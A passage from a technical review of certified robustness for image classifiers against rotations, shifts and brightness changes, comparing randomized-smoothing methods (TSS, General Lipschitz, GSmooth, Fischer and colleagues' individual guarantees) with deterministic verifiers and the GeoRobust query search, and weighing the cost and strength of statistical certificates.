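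On CIFAR-10 with 10-degree rotations, TSS certified 70.6 per cent of images, compared with 63.2 per cent for Certified Geometric Training (CGT), and TSS had slightly higher clean accuracy. But TSS used a much deeper, 110-layer network and took 53 seconds per image, while CGT's verifier takes less than half a second.

### What the TSS proofs leave out

Before classifying a rotated image, TSS blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle. This avoids sudden jumps where the rotation brings empty areas into the frame, but discards about a fifth of the picture.

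TSS can prove robustness to rotation combined with brightness changes and a small amount of pixel noise. It has no proof for rotation combined with shifts, which lowered accuracy far more in Engstrom and colleagues' grid search than either change alone.

Li and colleagues also tested smoothing on image changes outside the proofs. On the heaviest level of CIFAR-10-C, a network smoothed for blur, shifts, brightness and contrast averaged 67.4 per cent accuracy over 19 corruptions, compared with 53.9 for an ordinary network. Under the brightness corruption, however, it scored only 71.8 per cent, compared with 82.4 for the ordinary network. The reason may simply be that its accuracy on clean images was already 11 points lower. Li and colleagues suspect instead that such severely altered images are hard even for people to recognise, but the ordinary network's higher score is evidence against this.

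### A photograph that arrives already rotated

With pixel noise, a verifier can check a photograph after someone has tampered with it. If the classifier's answer is constant within a distance r of the altered image, and the alteration was smaller than r, then the original is also within that distance and gets the same answer. This fails for rotation because, with interpolation, rotating the altered image back doesn't restore the original.

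Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A distributional guarantee uses proofs on known, unrotated test images to estimate how often future images will be safe. An individual guarantee covers a particular, newly arrived image. TSS and DeepG give only distributional guarantees.

Their method uses two levels of voting. The outer vote is over random rotation angles. At each angle, an inner vote over copies of the image with added pixel noise keeps the answer constant within a radius E. E is a bound on the interpolation error, which is the difference between rotating an image twice and rotating it once by the total angle. With 200 angles and 2,500 noisy copies at each, one ImageNet image takes 500,000 runs of the network, or nearly seven minutes on two gaming GPUs.

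There are three ways to obtain E:

- The program can compute it for each test image, which gives a distributional guarantee.
- It can estimate one value from the training images that should also hold for most new ones. On ImageNet, E = 0.95 covered at least 75 per cent of images and gave 12 per cent certified accuracy at 30 degrees. Raising E to 1.35 covered 99 per cent of images, but certified accuracy fell to 6 per cent.
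- It can work backwards from the image that arrived to every original that could have produced it. Each pixel of the rotated image limits the values of the old pixels it came from. In a worked example with a rotation between 23 and 26 degrees, this narrows one original pixel to between 0.73 and 1. This gives the strongest guarantee but is expensive to run on each incoming image.

The best ImageNet result was 16 per cent certified accuracy at 30 degrees, with 99 per cent confidence, about half of what TSS reached. It is also a weaker claim. Bounding the error over all angles took too long for large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error at ten random angles. Formally, the certificate then holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, since a programming bug affected the ones first published.)

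They also tried voting over 1,000 random rotations with an ordinary network, ignoring the interpolation error. This gives no guarantee, but it raised accuracy on attacked images from 26 to 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 56 to 76 per cent on ImageNet. Both classifiers were tested on the same attacked images, which were apparently chosen to fool the network without the vote. An attack designed to fool the vote might therefore be more effective.

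### Computing the guarantee numerically

TSS needs a separate derivation for each transformation and each distribution of its parameters. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces these derivations with one numerical procedure for all resolvable transformations.

It asks how quickly the vote can shift as the transformation's parameters β move away from "no change". For a given vote share, the program looks for the worst possible network, the one whose votes would shift fastest. It draws random samples, sorts them by how strongly a small change in β affects their probability, and assigns the votes to the most sensitive ones. This bounds the speed of change by a product p(s)·g(β), where s is the combined share of the wrong classes. If the right class starts with a share of h, the wrong classes have to grow from 1 − h to 1/2 before the answer can change, so the image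 is safe if

∫ g(β) along the path < ∫ ds/p(s) from 1 − h to 1/2

When brightness shifts are normally distributed, this reproduces the TSS formula. The program computes both functions once for each network and transformation. Each image then needs only a vote, which used 1,000 samples in the experiments.

The table shows the certified accuracy, in per cent, that Korzh and colleagues later reported for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. GSmooth, a 2022 method by Hao and colleagues, uses a second network to approximate the transformation, so it can also handle transformations that have no convenient formula.

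| Allowed change | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69 | 68 | 67 |
| Blur | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| Shifts of 56 pixels | 49 | 28 | 45 |
| Contrast ±40%, brightness ±0.4 | 62 | 59 | 62 |
| Brightness ±0.2, shifts of 56 pixels | 46 | 2 | – |
| Contrast ±20%, shifts of 25 pixels | 9 | – | – |

The three methods score nearly the same on brightness and contrast. The larger gaps may be due in large part to the settings. Li and colleagues had reported 50 per cent for TSS with shifts of up to 100 pixels, but TSS gets only 28 per cent here with smaller shifts. Korzh and colleagues probably produced the GSmooth numbers themselves, because the first version of their paper noted that GSmooth had no published ImageNet results.

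The last row shows a limit of smoothing over several parameters. Each vote is on an image with all the random changes applied at once, and when wide contrast changes are combined with shifts, the right class often gets less than half the votes. Unlike a deterministic verifier, a smoothed classifier doesn't need more pieces for each added parameter, but the images it votes on become harder to recognise.

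Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle rotation. Their stated error probability of 0.1 per cent also seems incomplete. It accounts for the limited number of votes on each image, but not for errors in the functions p and g, which are themselves estimated from random samples.

### Searching with queries alone

GeoRobust (2023) searches for the worst combination of geometric parameters using only the original classifier's outputs, so it needs neither layer bounds nor a vote. It divides the parameter space into cells, runs the network at their centres and divides the most promising cells further. A GPU can process many of these queries at once, and the method doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

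Such a search can prove something only if the loss can't change too quickly between queries. Suppose the right class leads by 2 points at the centre of a cell, and the lead can't change by more than 5 points per degree. The classification then stays correct within 0.4 degrees either way. If the lead were the same at the centre of every cell, 75 cells would cover rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Three parameters with equally fine cells would require about 420,000.

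GeoRobust's guarantee holds only if the loss has a limited slope, the "5 points per degree", which black-box queries can't confirm. Queries can show that the loss is at least that steep somewhere, but they can't rule out a steeper dip between two queried angles. If a program rotates the image by copying the nearest pixel instead of interpolating, the loss jumps and no finite limit exists. Smoothing solves this problem because a vote over random noise has a known maximum slope, whatever the network.

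GeoRobust doesn't depend on this assumption when it's used to find failures, because any transformation it finds that fools the network is a real failure. Wang, Xu and colleagues, who developed it, could search a ResNet-50 in a few seconds per image. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, they found that networks with more parameters tended to be more robust. Wani and colleagues didn't find this pattern in their smaller vision-language models, though their tests included other kinds of change.

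Both black-box approaches could in principle work on vision-language models if the questions had a fixed set of answers, so that a program could count votes or compare scores. But if a model takes 0.1 seconds per answer, collecting 10,000 votes takes 17 minutes, and repeating this at 556 angles takes more than six days for one image and one question. The model would also have to answer correctly on very noisy images, which probably means fine-tuning it first.

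### How good is a statistical guarantee?

Critics consider occasional false certificates unacceptable in safety-critical systems such as cars and aircraft, where a certificate is supposed to rule out failure.

The usual defence is that users choose the error probability in advance and can make it very small with few extra votes. If all votes agree, proving a share above 84.1 per cent takes 40 votes for an error probability of one in a thousand, 80 for one in a million and 120 for one in a billion. Proofs for rotation need more votes because TSS divides the permitted error among all the tested angles, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the error permitted for each angle. The error also comes from unlucky draws rather than the image itself, so repeating the vote with new draws would expose most false certificates.

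This defence doesn't apply to every probability in the smoothing literature. If Fischer and colleagues' error bound covers 99 per cent of images, it may be wrong for the other 1 per cent, and taking more votes won't correct it.

Deterministic proofs also carry some uncertainty. Rounding errors can make a proof false, and this risk has no stated probability, unlike the risk of error in a smoothing vote. Even if every proof is correct, certified accuracy on a set of test images is still a statistical estimate.

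The objection about running time is harder to answer. A network trained with CGT and checked by a verifier classifies each new image in a single pass, while a smoothed classifier has to classify many transformed copies of the image and take a vote. In Fischer and colleagues' simplest version, 1,000 votes took 5.4 seconds per ImageNet image on two GPUs, which is about 160 times too slow for a camera that delivers 30 images per second. More GPUs would help directly because the votes are independent, and there is room for improvement in generating the rotated images, which took most of the 5.4 seconds. Using fewer votes would also save time, but it makes the answer more likely to differ from the one the certificate covers.

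There is so far no deterministic result for full-size photographs and large rotations to compare with TSS's 30.4 per cent. That figure applies only to the classifier that votes, so running the same ResNet-50 once per image to save time gives no guarantee for its answers.
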